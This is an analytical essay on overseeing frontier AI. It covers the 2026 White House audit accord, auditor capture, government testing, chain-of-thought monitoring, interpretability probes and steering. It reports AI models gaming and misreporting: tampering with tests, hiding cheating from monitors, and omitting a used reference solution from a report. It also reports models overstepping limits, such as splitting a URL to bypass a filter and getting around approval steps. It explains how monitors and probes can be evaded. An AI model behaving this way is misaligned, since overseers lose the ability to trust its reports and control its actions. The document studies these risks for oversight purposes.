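On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX. The accord runs to two pages, and Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that it asks for:

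- Internal controls should monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use. They should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from getting into other people's systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team should check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator should also assess whether the controls work.
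- An independent committee of the board should receive reports from the internal teams and the external auditor, and make sure that the company fixes what they find.

The accord goes well beyond what some signatories had offered a year earlier. The Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored contained no commitment to an independent audit. The accord also calls for checking whether the controls work, which is harder than checking whether staff followed the procedure.

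But it is voluntary, although according to its text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the aim was to give the public and customers "confidence that the technology works in the way that we intend", according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). He called the accord a start and said it wasn't the only thing companies would ever do. The public should have that confidence only if the audits are good.

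The accord originally had no deadlines. The White House published some on 3 December, and Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should "aim" to have held a meeting of the board committee to review compliance. There is no deadline for an auditor to finish its work.

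The order of these deadlines is odd because a company can hire its auditor a month before it has settled the standards that the auditor will presumably apply. It could therefore choose an auditor, learn what she is likely to find, and then write standards that it already meets. A more innocent explanation is that hiring somebody is quicker than writing technical standards. A good auditor might also help a company see what its standards lack, but if she helps to write them, she will later be checking her own work.

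Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, makes the more basic criticism that the accord calls for independent assessment without defining who is qualified to do it, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. Her example is an audit firm that agrees to a narrow scope and issues a favourable report on controls it helped to design. She wants auditors to disclose their commercial relationships before they start, explain their methods and submit to independent quality review.

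Desai runs Schellman, a company that sells accredited AI audits, so she would gain from rules that favoured accredited auditors. Such rules could also exclude nonprofits like METR, which know far more about testing dangerous capabilities than a typical accounting or security firm. Desai concedes in her article that technical evaluators and assurance professionals have different skills and that neither group is automatically qualified to assess everything. Her financial interest is a reason to be wary of her remedy, but her description of the gap fits the accord's brief terms.

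The four layers also don't give the public a right to read anything. The auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board. This may lead to improvements, since directors can be sued and some take the job seriously, but people outside the company could still learn only that an auditor exists.

In Tirole's model, a developer that picks, pays and can rehire its auditor has many ways to reward leniency. The accord includes none of the remedies that worked in Gujarat, though one of them, repeating some of the auditor's measurements, might be easier with AI than with factory chimneys. A second evaluator could rerun some of the safeguard tests on the public product from an ordinary customer account, without the developer knowing which account was hers.

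So far there are only arguments that the accord's audits could be captured. In early December the deadline for hiring an auditor had not yet passed, so no audit could have misled anyone. The conditions resemble those that produced false reports in Gujarat, but AI developers have more reason than a dyeing plant to want an honest audit. A missed flaw could lead to another incident like the one at Hugging Face, possibly with a hospital as the victim.

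### How much an audit could detect

An audit of an AI company can be anything from a week of testing to a permanent presence inside the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to distinguish these audits. At higher levels, the auditor relies less on what the company tells her and examines the whole company, whereas at lower levels she can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system.

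Suppose, for example, that a developer claims its safeguards stop its best model from helping with attacks on power stations, and that only 50 employees can use a version without safeguards.

At level 1, the auditor tests the system the company gives her. She might find that the safeguards fail when she writes in another language. She would have to take the company's word about the 50 employees, and probably also that the model she tested is the one customers get.

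At level 2, the auditor gets more non-public information and looks at risks across the company. She could read the access records and interview staff, and might learn something the company itself may not have known, such as that 400 people can use the unrestricted version because nobody closed the accounts of former contractors.

At level 3, the auditor must verify more for herself. She might extract a list of accounts directly from the company's systems instead of reading one the company prepared, and find that the prepared list had left out an entire office. At level 4, she could rule out significant deception, such as forged records or a specially well-behaved model that the company shows only to auditors.

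Brundage and colleagues regard level 1 as the peak of current practice. They recommend it as a baseline for all developers who are within about a year of the state of the art, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

This matters for capture because the audits possible today are much better at finding mistakes than lies. The managers in Karachi who showed inspectors forged training forms would have had a good chance of passing a level 1 audit. Some lies will still come out, as those forgeries did when an inspector questioned the workers, and level 2 audits include such interviews. But a clean report at level 1 or level 2 can't show that a determined developer is hiding nothing.

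An audit with a low level of assurance is still better than no audit if the report states that level plainly. If companies advertise every level as "independently audited", the cheapest one will work just as well for publicity, and the scheme could encourage audit-washing. Brundage and colleagues want a standard report format that states the level of assurance and the scope. They also propose a body to oversee the auditors, with the power to revoke their accreditation. It would be modelled on the one that supervises the auditors of American public companies.

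The paper is less definite about money. It recommends rules to stop companies shopping around for a favourable auditor, cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Its co-authors include people from METR and Apollo Research, which evaluate models, and from UL Solutions, a testing and certification company. More auditing would bring such organisations more work, though the paper says that its co-authors don't necessarily endorse everything in it.

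### When the government does the testing

A government evaluator doesn't depend on developers for fees or repeat contracts, which removes the main weakness of private audits. In the United States, that evaluator is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that new agreements in May let CAISI evaluate more developers' models before and after release. OpenAI and Anthropic had similar partnerships from 2024, and JBizNews reports that every major American developer now takes part. CAISI can also test models in classified settings, where few private evaluators could work.

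But government evaluators answer to politicians, who have interests of their own. The government buys AI for its armed forces, wants American companies to beat Chinese ones, and may want to reward or punish a particular developer. Political control could do the same damage as capture, though it doesn't fit the definition given at the start because the government is the overseer, not the party being overseen. Evaluators might give an undeserved clean report to a developer with friends in the White House, or fail one without them for reasons unrelated to safety.

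In early August 2026 the administration met with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies about a voluntary framework for reviewing new models before launch. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) reported that there was no plan yet to make the details public. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that only a select group of companies would know the details.

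Some details came out anyway. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), the government reportedly asked for models as close to launch-ready as possible, and various officials will run the review instead of a single agency. The review appears to exclude models whose weights anyone can download, including the Chinese ones that worry Washington most.

The results of testing a nearly finished model will apply to what people use. But the evaluators arrive when the developer has set a launch date and has the most to lose from a delay. When several offices share the review, it may also be hard to find out who was responsible for a bad decision.

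Keeping the test questions secret is reasonable, since a developer could train its model to answer them and some would be useful to terrorists. This doesn't explain why the public can't know who conducts the review, what counts as failing and what happens next. The secrecy also favours the companies under review, which know the rules, over the users the review is meant to protect.

In September a coalition wrote to the administration about publicly releasing the White House AI framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) lists both the progressive Center for American Progress and the conservative Americans for Prosperity as signatories, though the two rarely agree on how to regulate business.

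The Center for American Progress has questioned whether the review is voluntary. In June the administration used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Fable and Mythos models from public access. The think tank argues that this implicitly threatened every developer that might decline a future request. It also links the government's treatment of Anthropic to a dispute over a contract for AI services on classified systems. The think tank opposes much of what this administration does, and Mythos did have hacking abilities that would alarm any government. Whatever the motive, a developer that has seen a competitor forced to withdraw its models has good reason to cooperate with officials, even on requests unrelated to safety.

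CAISI itself shows signs of being under political pressure. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, was reportedly pushed out as its director after four days, according to Axios. The Associated Press has reported that CAISI's staff were asked to report informally to the White House. In public, the centre presents its work as independent. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, said in May that "Independent, rigorous measurement science is essential" to understanding the most advanced AI and what it means for national security.

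A president is entitled to know what a federal agency has found and to replace its director. Informal reporting is more worrying because it may leave no record. If an official phoned the centre and asked it to tone down a finding, neither Congress nor the developer's competitors could easily find out.

The framework's secrecy is documented, but the evidence of pressure on CAISI comes from press reports, and the claim that politics changed a test result remains unproven. Outsiders could check that claim more easily if CAISI published its methods and results, even after a delay. Britain's AI Security Institute also tests leading models before release, and an unexplained difference between its findings and CAISI's on the same model would at least give outsiders a place to start investigating.

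## Chain-of-thought monitoring

An outside evaluator usually gets a few days or weeks with a new model before its release. A monitor can keep checking the model after release, on every task, because most leading models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, in ordinary language before they answer or act. The developer has a second model read this text and flag signs of misconduct for people to investigate.

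### What a monitor catches

Developers train these reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model gives each attempt a score, called the reward, and training makes whatever led to high rewards more likely. In a coding task, the reward may depend on whether the finished program passes a set of tests. A model can get that reward by writing a good program or by tampering with the tests, and tampering is often easier.

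*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, describes how a team at OpenAI caught one of its own models cheating on a coding task in 2025. The model had to fix some software and noticed that the tests checked only one function. It wrote that a genuine solution would be "Hard", and that it could "fudge" the result by making the function always return "true". The monitor, an older and weaker model called GPT-4o, flagged the attempt.

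During the same training run, the model found two ways to cheat that worked on nearly every task. It could quit before all the tests had run, or it could trigger an error that made the testing software skip them. A monitor that read the model's reasoning and actions caught 95% of these cheats, while one that saw only the actions caught 60%. The difference was larger for quitting early, which the first monitor caught 93% of the time and the second 40%.

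These percentages cover only two cheats, which the researchers already knew about and could find with a simple text search. They say they came across few other cheats that the monitor had missed, but they hadn't looked systematically.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why a model would write down its plan to cheat. On hard tasks it has to write out some of its reasoning, because it can do only a limited amount internally before it produces the next piece of text. On easier tasks it tends to write out its reasoning anyway. Training normally rewards only the result, so the model has no reason to make its reasoning look acceptable. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) compares the chain of thought to a private space where a person can think without fear of punishment.

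Reasoning that shows no misconduct doesn't prove that a model is behaving well. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic used tools to read the internal state of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026. In about 29% of transcripts from behavioural tests, the model suspected that it was being tested but didn't mention this in its reasoning.

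A monitor can also misjudge reasoning that it can read. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked a jury of three AI models to grade other models' analyses of security flaws. The jury saw the code, the reasoning and the correct answer. Its grades for one model's analyses were right 42% of the time, while always giving the most common grade would have been right 53% of the time. Monitors may do better at their usual job of spotting stated plans to cheat, which is probably easier than judging a technical argument.

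### The model and the company behind it

At first, the developer oversees the model. A model that learns to keep its cheating out of its reasoning is gaming the monitor, much as the nursing home's aides gamed the inspector's cameras by moving to the bathrooms. The developer can still respond by changing the monitor or retraining the model.

But the developer also vouches for the model to customers, auditors and governments, and may cite the monitor's results as evidence. In that role, the developer is the party being overseen, and it owns the model, the monitor and the record.

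Suppose a developer learns that its model still cheats but no longer mentions it in its chain of thought. Fixing this would take months of retraining, while doing nothing would keep the monitor's reports clean. If the developer did nothing and kept citing those reports as evidence of safety, it would have captured the monitor and would be giving false assurance without having to forge anything.

### Why rewarding clean reasoning backfires

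A developer with a good monitor will be tempted to use it in training, by lowering the reward whenever the monitor flags an attempt as cheating. This can teach the model to hide its cheating rather than stop.

Suppose honest work earns a model an average reward of 0.6, because some honest attempts fail, while cheating always passes the tests and earns 1. The developer subtracts 0.5 from the reward for every attempt the monitor flags. The monitor flags 90% of cheating the model states in its reasoning, but only 10% of cheating it leaves unstated.

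| What the model does | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Works honestly | 0.6 |
| Cheats and states it | 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55 |
| Cheats without stating it | 1 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95 |

Cheating that the model states in its chain of thought now earns slightly less reward than honest work, as the developer intended, but cheating that it leaves unstated earns much more than either. The model's attempts vary, and training reinforces the ones that score well, so the model can learn to cheat without stating it even if it never reasons about the rewards.

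A heavier penalty is only a partial solution. The penalty would have to be above 4 for honest work to earn more than unstated cheating. At 5, unstated cheating would earn 0.5, but so would honest work if the monitor wrongly flagged 2% of honest attempts. If the model got better at hiding, so that the monitor flagged only 5% of unstated cheating, cheating would earn 0.75 at the same penalty. As with the auditor in Tirole's model, even a large penalty has little effect when the chance of detection is low.

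Baker and colleagues were the first to demonstrate this effect in an experiment. They trained a less advanced model on coding tasks and told it not to edit the tests, but did not prevent it from doing so. They counted an attempt as cheating if the program passed every test but failed at least one after they undid the model's edits.

With no penalty, the model cheated more as training went on and openly described the cheating in its reasoning. By halfway through training, a monitor that read only the reasoning caught almost all of the cheating.

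The researchers then trained the model again, but this time it earned the reward only if its program passed the tests and the monitor raised no flag. At first, the model found more honest solutions and cheated no more than the version trained without the penalty. With further training, it learned to cheat without mentioning it in its reasoning. It still cheated less than the other version, but at a significant rate, and the monitor now caught almost none of it. In one attempt, the model reasoned about sensible ways to fix the program and which files to check, then edited a test so that it would always pass.

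The researchers knew the model was still cheating because they had designed the tasks so that they could count the cheats without the monitor. A developer that relied on the monitor alone would have concluded that the penalty had worked.

The experiment was artificial in one respect: the monitor couldn't see the model's actions. If it had seen them, it would have had a good chance of noticing an edited test. More complicated cheating may also require written reasoning. So the experiment shows that training pressure can ruin the monitor, but not how much pressure it takes in a commercial model.

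Baker and colleagues recommend leaving the chain of thought alone, even if the resulting model is slightly less capable or costs more to run, a trade-off they call a "monitorability tax". Training a model against readings of its internal state carries a similar risk. Baker and colleagues also describe a subtler pressure that is hard to avoid. If developers fix only the flaws in their tests that the monitor catches, the model can go on exploiting the ones the monitor misses. They had found no evidence of this.

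### Anthropic's training error

By 2026 the major developers knew about this danger, and two of them found that they had let it into their training by accident.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covers Claude Mythos Preview, disclosed that a technical error had given the code that calculates rewards access to the model's reasoning. The error affected about 8% of training episodes (single attempts at a task), all of them in office work, operating a computer through its screen, and a small set of science and engineering tasks. It had also affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

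Anthropic doesn't know whether the error changed how Mythos Preview reasons, but thinks it may have made the model better at keeping secrets. In one test, the model has to complete a hidden side task without revealing it. Among attempts with long reasoning, the success rate rose from about 0% for earlier models to 3.8%. That rate is still low, and it might have risen without the error because the model is more capable.

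*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, counts at least two independent incidents of this kind. A separate error had already exposed Opus 4.6's reasoning in a much smaller share of samples, less than 0.01%, near the end of its training. Redwood thinks one person could have produced a fairly reliable check in a couple of weeks. It suggests that somebody could have looked at 100 random examples of exactly what the reward code received.

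A check of 100 random episodes would very probably have caught the larger error. If 8% of episodes are faulty, the chance that the sample includes none of them is 0.92<sup>100</sup>, or about 1 in 4,000. The same check would have had at most a 1% chance of catching the smaller error. For errors like that, Redwood Research suggests changing only the reasoning in a sample of attempts and seeing whether the reward changes.

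Redwood Research praised Anthropic for disclosing the problem and conceded that the company's case for the model's safety did not depend much on readable reasoning. It also doubts that these accidents caused most of the damage. Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote the outside report on the Hugging Face breach, guesses that Anthropic's models write out much less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, mainly because of ordinary training on their answers. A model that learns to make its answers look good may learn to do the same with its reasoning. If he is right, a developer could prevent every such accident and still end up with a model whose written reasoning leaves out too much.

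### OpenAI's training error

In the same post, Redwood Research praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its own models' reasoning out of the reward. OpenAI then disclosed that it had made a similar mistake. Redwood Research follows these questions more closely than almost anyone, yet it had no way of knowing until then.

OpenAI had built a system to detect this kind of error and used it to search past training runs. The search showed that graders, the models that score attempts, had seen the reasoning during part of the training for several released models. For one of them, GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of attempts.

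OpenAI then looked for damage and found no clear loss of monitorability. Seeing the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on the graders' scores. The models' results on OpenAI's monitorability tests stayed fairly constant during the affected stages of training. OpenAI repeated the training for another model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found no effect on the test results.

OpenAI shared an early draft of its findings with Redwood Research, which published *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI and judged that its evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the error had raised about releasing these models.

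The remaining concern is about things a model would rarely mention. Suppose GPT-5.4 Thinking had written about wanting power in 0.1% of the attempts that the affected grader scored, and the grader had marked it down each time. That would be 0.1% of 1.5%, or 15 in every million attempts. OpenAI could easily miss so few when comparing scores, but the training was so extensive that they might still have taught the model to stop mentioning the subject. OpenAI would then have lost a warning sign, while the model's scores on the monitorability tests stayed the same. The reviewer estimated a roughly 3% chance that the error had suppressed something like this.

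That estimate depends on trusting OpenAI. The reviewer couldn't evaluate some key claims in the draft until OpenAI added more information, and the company still keeps the scale of its training secret for commercial reasons. The reviewer wrote that the findings would be "absolutely not convincing" to a reader who assumed OpenAI was reporting selectively to look good.

Both errors were accidents, and outsiders learned of them from the developers that made them. They show how easily training can degrade the instrument, but they are not evidence of capture. If a developer found such an error and didn't disclose it, the public would have trouble finding out.

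### A less readable model

Reasoning can also become less useful to a monitor even when nobody grades it. In December 2025 OpenAI found most leading reasoning models "fairly monitorable" and saw no substantial harm to monitorability from reinforcement learning at the scale it was then using. Nine months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

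OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes most of the decline to shorter reasoning that often leaves out the evidence a monitor needs. Sometimes the model writes almost nothing. It also has less need to write out its reasoning. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the models on mathematics problems without letting them write any reasoning, and rated the problems' difficulty in minutes. Astra could solve problems rated at about 31 minutes, compared with under 4 for its predecessor. The institute warned that Astra's figure might be too high if the model had seen some of the problems during training.

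OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not directly grade Astra's reasoning to any significant extent, and is still investigating why the model has become so much better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. It released Astra anyway, arguing that Astra respects security and safety restrictions more often than its predecessor did, and that its monitor reads the model's actions as well as its reasoning. In OpenAI's tests, Astra's misconduct was easier to detect from its actions alone than its predecessor's, though a monitor that saw everything generally did worse.

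This is a reasonable defence, but it relies partly on the model's good behaviour in tests, which is weaker evidence when it is harder to see why the model behaved well. OpenAI also promised not to accept further losses "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that its models are safe. It hasn't said what the limit is, so nobody outside the company could tell whether it had broken the promise. Still, OpenAI announced on the day of release that the instrument was working less well, which a company trying to capture it would be unlikely to do.

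### Who keeps the raw text

Leading developers show users a summary of a model's reasoning and keep the raw text themselves, much as police departments keep the footage from their officers' cameras.

One reason to keep a model's raw reasoning private is that a competitor could use it to train its own model cheaply, a practice known as distillation. Preventing this is a legitimate commercial interest and a good reason not to publish the reasoning, but it is a weaker reason to withhold it from an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement.

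The other reason to hide a model's reasoning from users is that showing it would create pressure to make it look safe. If someone asks for help making a dangerous chemical, a model may write down part of the method before it decides to refuse. A developer that showed users this text would have to stop the model from writing such things, most obviously by training the reasoning itself. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest having a separate model write a summary for users, so that the original reasoning can stay unrestricted.

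Korbak and colleagues take this worry seriously but don't treat it as decisive. They note that users who could see the reasoning could spot and report problems, but warn that publishing it could backfire because developers would want to avoid legal trouble and embarrassment. They make no recommendation either way, although their co-authors include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

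Summaries don't completely remove the pressure either. Baker and colleagues point out that if users read summaries before choosing which answer they prefer, and the developer trains on those choices, the model will still learn a little about which reasoning people like. Publishing the reasoning doesn't force a developer to train it. A company could accept the embarrassment and leave the training alone, though it would be constantly tempted to train the reasoning.

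Some developers, including Anthropic with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, have released models with their full reasoning visible. OpenAI included that model and two others released this way in the 2025 tests that found most leading models fairly monitorable. This is weak evidence that publishing a model's reasoning need not make it useless for monitoring, since the finding was about the group as a whole and the models differ in many other ways.

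The second reason is therefore a fair argument for caution about showing everyone the raw text, but not for withholding it from independent investigators. A few experts reading it in confidence would put far less pressure on a developer than millions of users would.

Investigators need the raw text because a summary can mislead them. Li and colleagues argue that a summary may leave out a model's hesitations and reversals and make its reasoning look more coherent than it was, but they didn't test summaries. Summaries can also be missing, as up to 80% were when Britain's AI Security Institute ran long simulated cyberattacks with Astra. The institute had intended to use such summaries to monitor the model during its own tests.

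Developers sometimes share the raw text. OpenAI, for example, shared it on its own terms with the outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI has also said that its reasoning monitor would probably have caught the agents if the monitor had been running.

None of this documents a developer hiding reasoning that would have exposed a dangerous model. Concern about withholding so far rests only on the argument that the developer has both the evidence and a reason to keep bad news to itself. A police department knows that someone who was at the scene may contradict its account, whereas often nobody outside the AI company will know that a particular piece of reasoning exists.

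### A proposal for regular disclosures

In a proposal updated in November 2026, Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, ask developers to publish the same set of facts every quarter or with each new model. They chose five from a list of 21 candidates:

- **Access.** Whether qualified outsiders can read the raw reasoning and check relevant details of the model's design. The design matters because some designs let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down.
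- **Naturalness.** How easily a person can follow the reasoning, on a scale from 0 to 4.
- **Faithfulness.** Whether the reasoning reflects how the model actually reached its answer, according to several kinds of test.
- **Detection.** What share of harmful behaviour gets past the monitor.
- **Uplift.** How much better a monitor does when it can read the reasoning as well as the actions.

Davies and Bearman checked what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October 2026. All three had fully disclosed uplift and partly disclosed the other four items. The proposal concludes that all five are feasible because at least one developer has reported each. That is a little generous, since no developer had fully disclosed any item except uplift. Access to the raw text would be the most valuable item, because outsiders can't check a developer's other figures without it.

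The proposal specifies what developers should report but not which tests they should use. Researchers whom Davies consulted advised leaving that choice open, which lets developers adopt better tests as they appear and makes it harder to train a model to pass a particular one. But a developer could also pick the test on which its model does best, and readers would struggle to compare companies, which Davies and Bearman admit is already a problem.

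Publishing a bad number also doesn't oblige a developer to do anything about it. Davies and Bearman hope that disclosure would make a decline hurt a company's reputation, and reassure each developer that its competitors were bearing the same burdens. They acknowledge that Astra is a discouraging example, since OpenAI reported the decline, attracted a lot of criticism and released the model anyway.

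Davies and Bearman's five items don't include whether the developer trained on the reasoning, because outsiders often can't verify this and developers regard their training methods as commercial secrets. A developer could therefore publish all five without mentioning an error like Anthropic's or OpenAI's. The published figures might reveal the damage, but OpenAI's scores stayed steady through its error.

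Davies and Bearman also want evaluators inside the companies, or an independent verification body, to repeat their check with deeper access. Such an evaluator could draw 100 training episodes at random and inspect the grader's inputs, without publishing anything about how the company trains its models.

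## Interpretability tools

Interpretability tools examine the numbers a model computes to produce each word, so they can detect things that its written chain of thought leaves out. Anthropic used such tools to find that Claude Mythos Preview often suspected it was being tested without saying so. Unlike a police camera, which only records an officer, some of these tools can also change the model's behaviour by changing those numbers.

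### How to read a concept and how to change it

For each piece of text it processes, a language model computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small formula that estimates from one such list, h, whether a concept is present, for example the idea that the conversation is a test. To build one, researchers record activations on many examples with the concept and many without it. A computer then finds the weights w and the constant b that best separate the two groups. The probe's score is

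w·h + b

which means multiplying each number in h by its weight, adding up the results, and adding b. A score above zero counts as a yes.

Suppose h contains only three numbers, (2, −1, 3), although real activations contain thousands. If the weights are (0.5, 1, 1) and b is −2, the score is 1 − 1 + 3 − 2 = 1, which is a sign that the model is treating the conversation as a test.

Steering adds another list of numbers, v, to the activations while the model is running, so that h becomes

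h + av

where a sets how hard to push and in which direction. If researchers use the probe's weights as v and set a to −1, the activations become (1.5, −2, 2) and the score falls to −1.25. The model continues from the altered numbers, and may now respond as if the conversation were real.

Steering changes the probe's score by a(w·v), so anyone who can steer a model can also change the score. But the probe measures only one direction, so the score stays the same when w·v is zero. For example, adding (2, −1, 0) to the original activations gives (4, −2, 3), which doubles two of the three numbers but leaves the score at 1.

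Researchers can use the same vector to measure how much a model suspects it is being tested and to suppress that suspicion. For Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model, researchers recorded the model's activations on a sentence about an AI undergoing a test and on a matching sentence about an ordinary conversation. They took the difference between the two sets of activations as a vector. They used this vector and two others like it first to measure the suspicion and later to suppress it.

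Naseem (2026) points out in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* that an accurate probe shows that the activations contain some information, but not that the model uses it. Steering helps to settle that question, because if changing a concept's representation in the activations changes the model's behaviour, the model probably uses that representation.

### What a dashboard shows

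A dashboard runs many probes at once and displays their scores, so that someone can notice when the score for "deception" or "suspects a test" rises. Anthropic used a similar system while training Mythos 5. During most of post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, probes checked every transcript for signs of dishonesty, cheating, emotions and suspicion of a test. Another Claude model sorted the transcripts with the highest scores, and people read the worst ones.

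The labels on such a dashboard need careful interpretation. A probe for "feeling bored" flagged one transcript in which the model found a coding task's reference solution in the project's history, used it, and did not mention this in its final report.

Anthropic also used a newer tool, a natural language autoencoder, which translates activations into short descriptions. In one test, the model's instructions forbade internet access and a filter blocked its first attempt to fetch a page. The model wrote that it would just see whether the network was reachable, then split the web address into fragments that the filter wouldn't recognise. The tool produced the description "string concatenation trick to bypass URL filter". Anthropic warns that the tool can produce false descriptions, so a description like this is only a lead for an investigator to follow up.

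Only the developer of a closed model like Claude can use interpretability tools on it or let others do so. As with the chain of thought, the developer is the party being overseen, yet it owns both the tools and the record.

### Training until the readings look clean

If a developer lowers a model's reward whenever a deception probe gives a high score, the scores may drop only because the model now deceives people in a way the probe doesn't detect. Developers run the same risk when they penalise visible reasoning about cheating.

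*Neural Chameleons* (2025) found that deliberate training can teach a model to evade probes, including ones not used in training, without hurting its scores on standard capability tests. There is no documented case of a developer using this form of capture to make a commercial model look safe.

Developers can have a good reason to train on probe scores. *Features as Rewards* (2026) used them to teach a model to retract or correct its false statements, and reduced such statements by 58% when the system also chose the best of 32 attempts. The probes read the activations of the original model, not the one in training, so the model in training couldn't improve its score just by changing its own activations. It could still learn to write falsehoods that the original model failed to recognise.

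Anthropic states that it never used probe scores as a direct training signal for Mythos 5, but it did sometimes fix training problems that the probes had revealed. Those fixes were reasonable, but they make the remaining problems more likely to be ones the probes miss. Baker and colleagues raised the same worry about chain-of-thought monitors.

A developer can also get a favorable result by choosing which tool to report. Anthropic measured Mythos 5's suspicion that it was being tested with probes, with the natural language autoencoder, and by asking the model afterwards how likely it was that it had been in a test. On scenarios built from real coding sessions, the probes gave about the same scores as they did for real use. The other two methods showed markedly more suspicion. A developer that published only the probe scores could have argued that its model couldn't tell these tests from real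 work. Anthropic published all three measures and pointed out that they agreed only weakly.

People have already used interpretability to give false assurance about AI in general. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, arguing against AI regulation, wrongly claimed that recent advances had "resolved" the problem of models being black boxes. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field published three years later, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still list many behaviours that nobody can explain. They want researchers to report how much of a model they examined. "We found no mechanism for deception among the most influential tenth of the components" is a much weaker claim than "there is no mechanism for deception", but a researcher might be able to support it. Andreessen Horowitz was talking about a whole field, not vouching for a particular model, so its claim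 is an example of overselling rather than of a captured dashboard.

### Changing a model's awareness of being tested

A model may behave better when it detects signs that it is being tested, as factory managers do when an inspector visits. Evaluators can use steering to suppress this detection and see how the model's behavior changes.

Hua et al. (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, checked this method on a model they had trained to add type hints (notes on what kind of data a piece of code handles) more often in tests than in real use. With steering, the model behaved in tests as it would have in real use. They took the steering vector from the model as it was before this training, so they didn't need to know in advance what they were looking for.

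Anthropic has used steering on its own models since at least 2025. *Tim Hua's Shortform* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 became more aware of tests as post-training went on, and that steering reduced how often it mentioned them. For Mythos 5, Anthropic chose 200 scenarios in which the model was relatively likely to mention a test, and suppressed each of its three vectors in turn. Suppressing one made the model talk about tests significantly less and misbehave more. For example, it more often accepted claims of authority it couldn't verify and got around steps that required approval. Suppressing the other two had smaller, less consistent effects.

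Anthropic used steering here to make its own model look worse and published the result, which is the opposite of capture. But the size of the effect is uncertain. As a control, the researchers also steered with vectors unrelated to tests, such as the difference between a train arriving and a train leaving. Some of these changed misbehaviour by a comparable amount, so part of the increase may come simply from disturbing the model.

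Other models respond differently. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that steering models towards awareness of a test made them carry out hypothetical harmful tasks more often. On tasks with real data the effect varied, and steering Qwen3 away from awareness doubled the rate. An evaluator who could choose the direction and report only one result could therefore make some models look better or worse.

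A dishonest developer could go further by steering a model towards caution during an outside audit and selling it without the steering. There is no evidence that anyone has done this. But an auditor who accesses the model through the developer's servers would have trouble ruling it out, because she can't see what happens to the activations between her question and the answer.

The temptation may grow as models get better at recognising tests. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that the internal activity of another model, Claude Sonnet 5, largely distinguished tests from real use, although this had so far affected its behaviour only modestly.

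### Profiling the user

Activations also contain information about the person a model is talking to. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), Chen and colleagues built probes that estimated a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of an open-source chatbot. A panel beside the chat displayed these estimates during the conversation. Users could also change them, and the chatbot then responded as if to a different person. People who tried it appreciated seeing the estimates, which helped them notice biased answers.

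The same panel would serve the company's interests if the company alone could see it. For example, a customer might ask a lender's chatbot about mortgages without mentioning her income. Her vocabulary and questions could still produce activations that a probe scores as "low socioeconomic status". The lender could send the score to its marketing department, which would then offer her a more expensive loan. She couldn't correct the estimate because she wouldn't know it existed.

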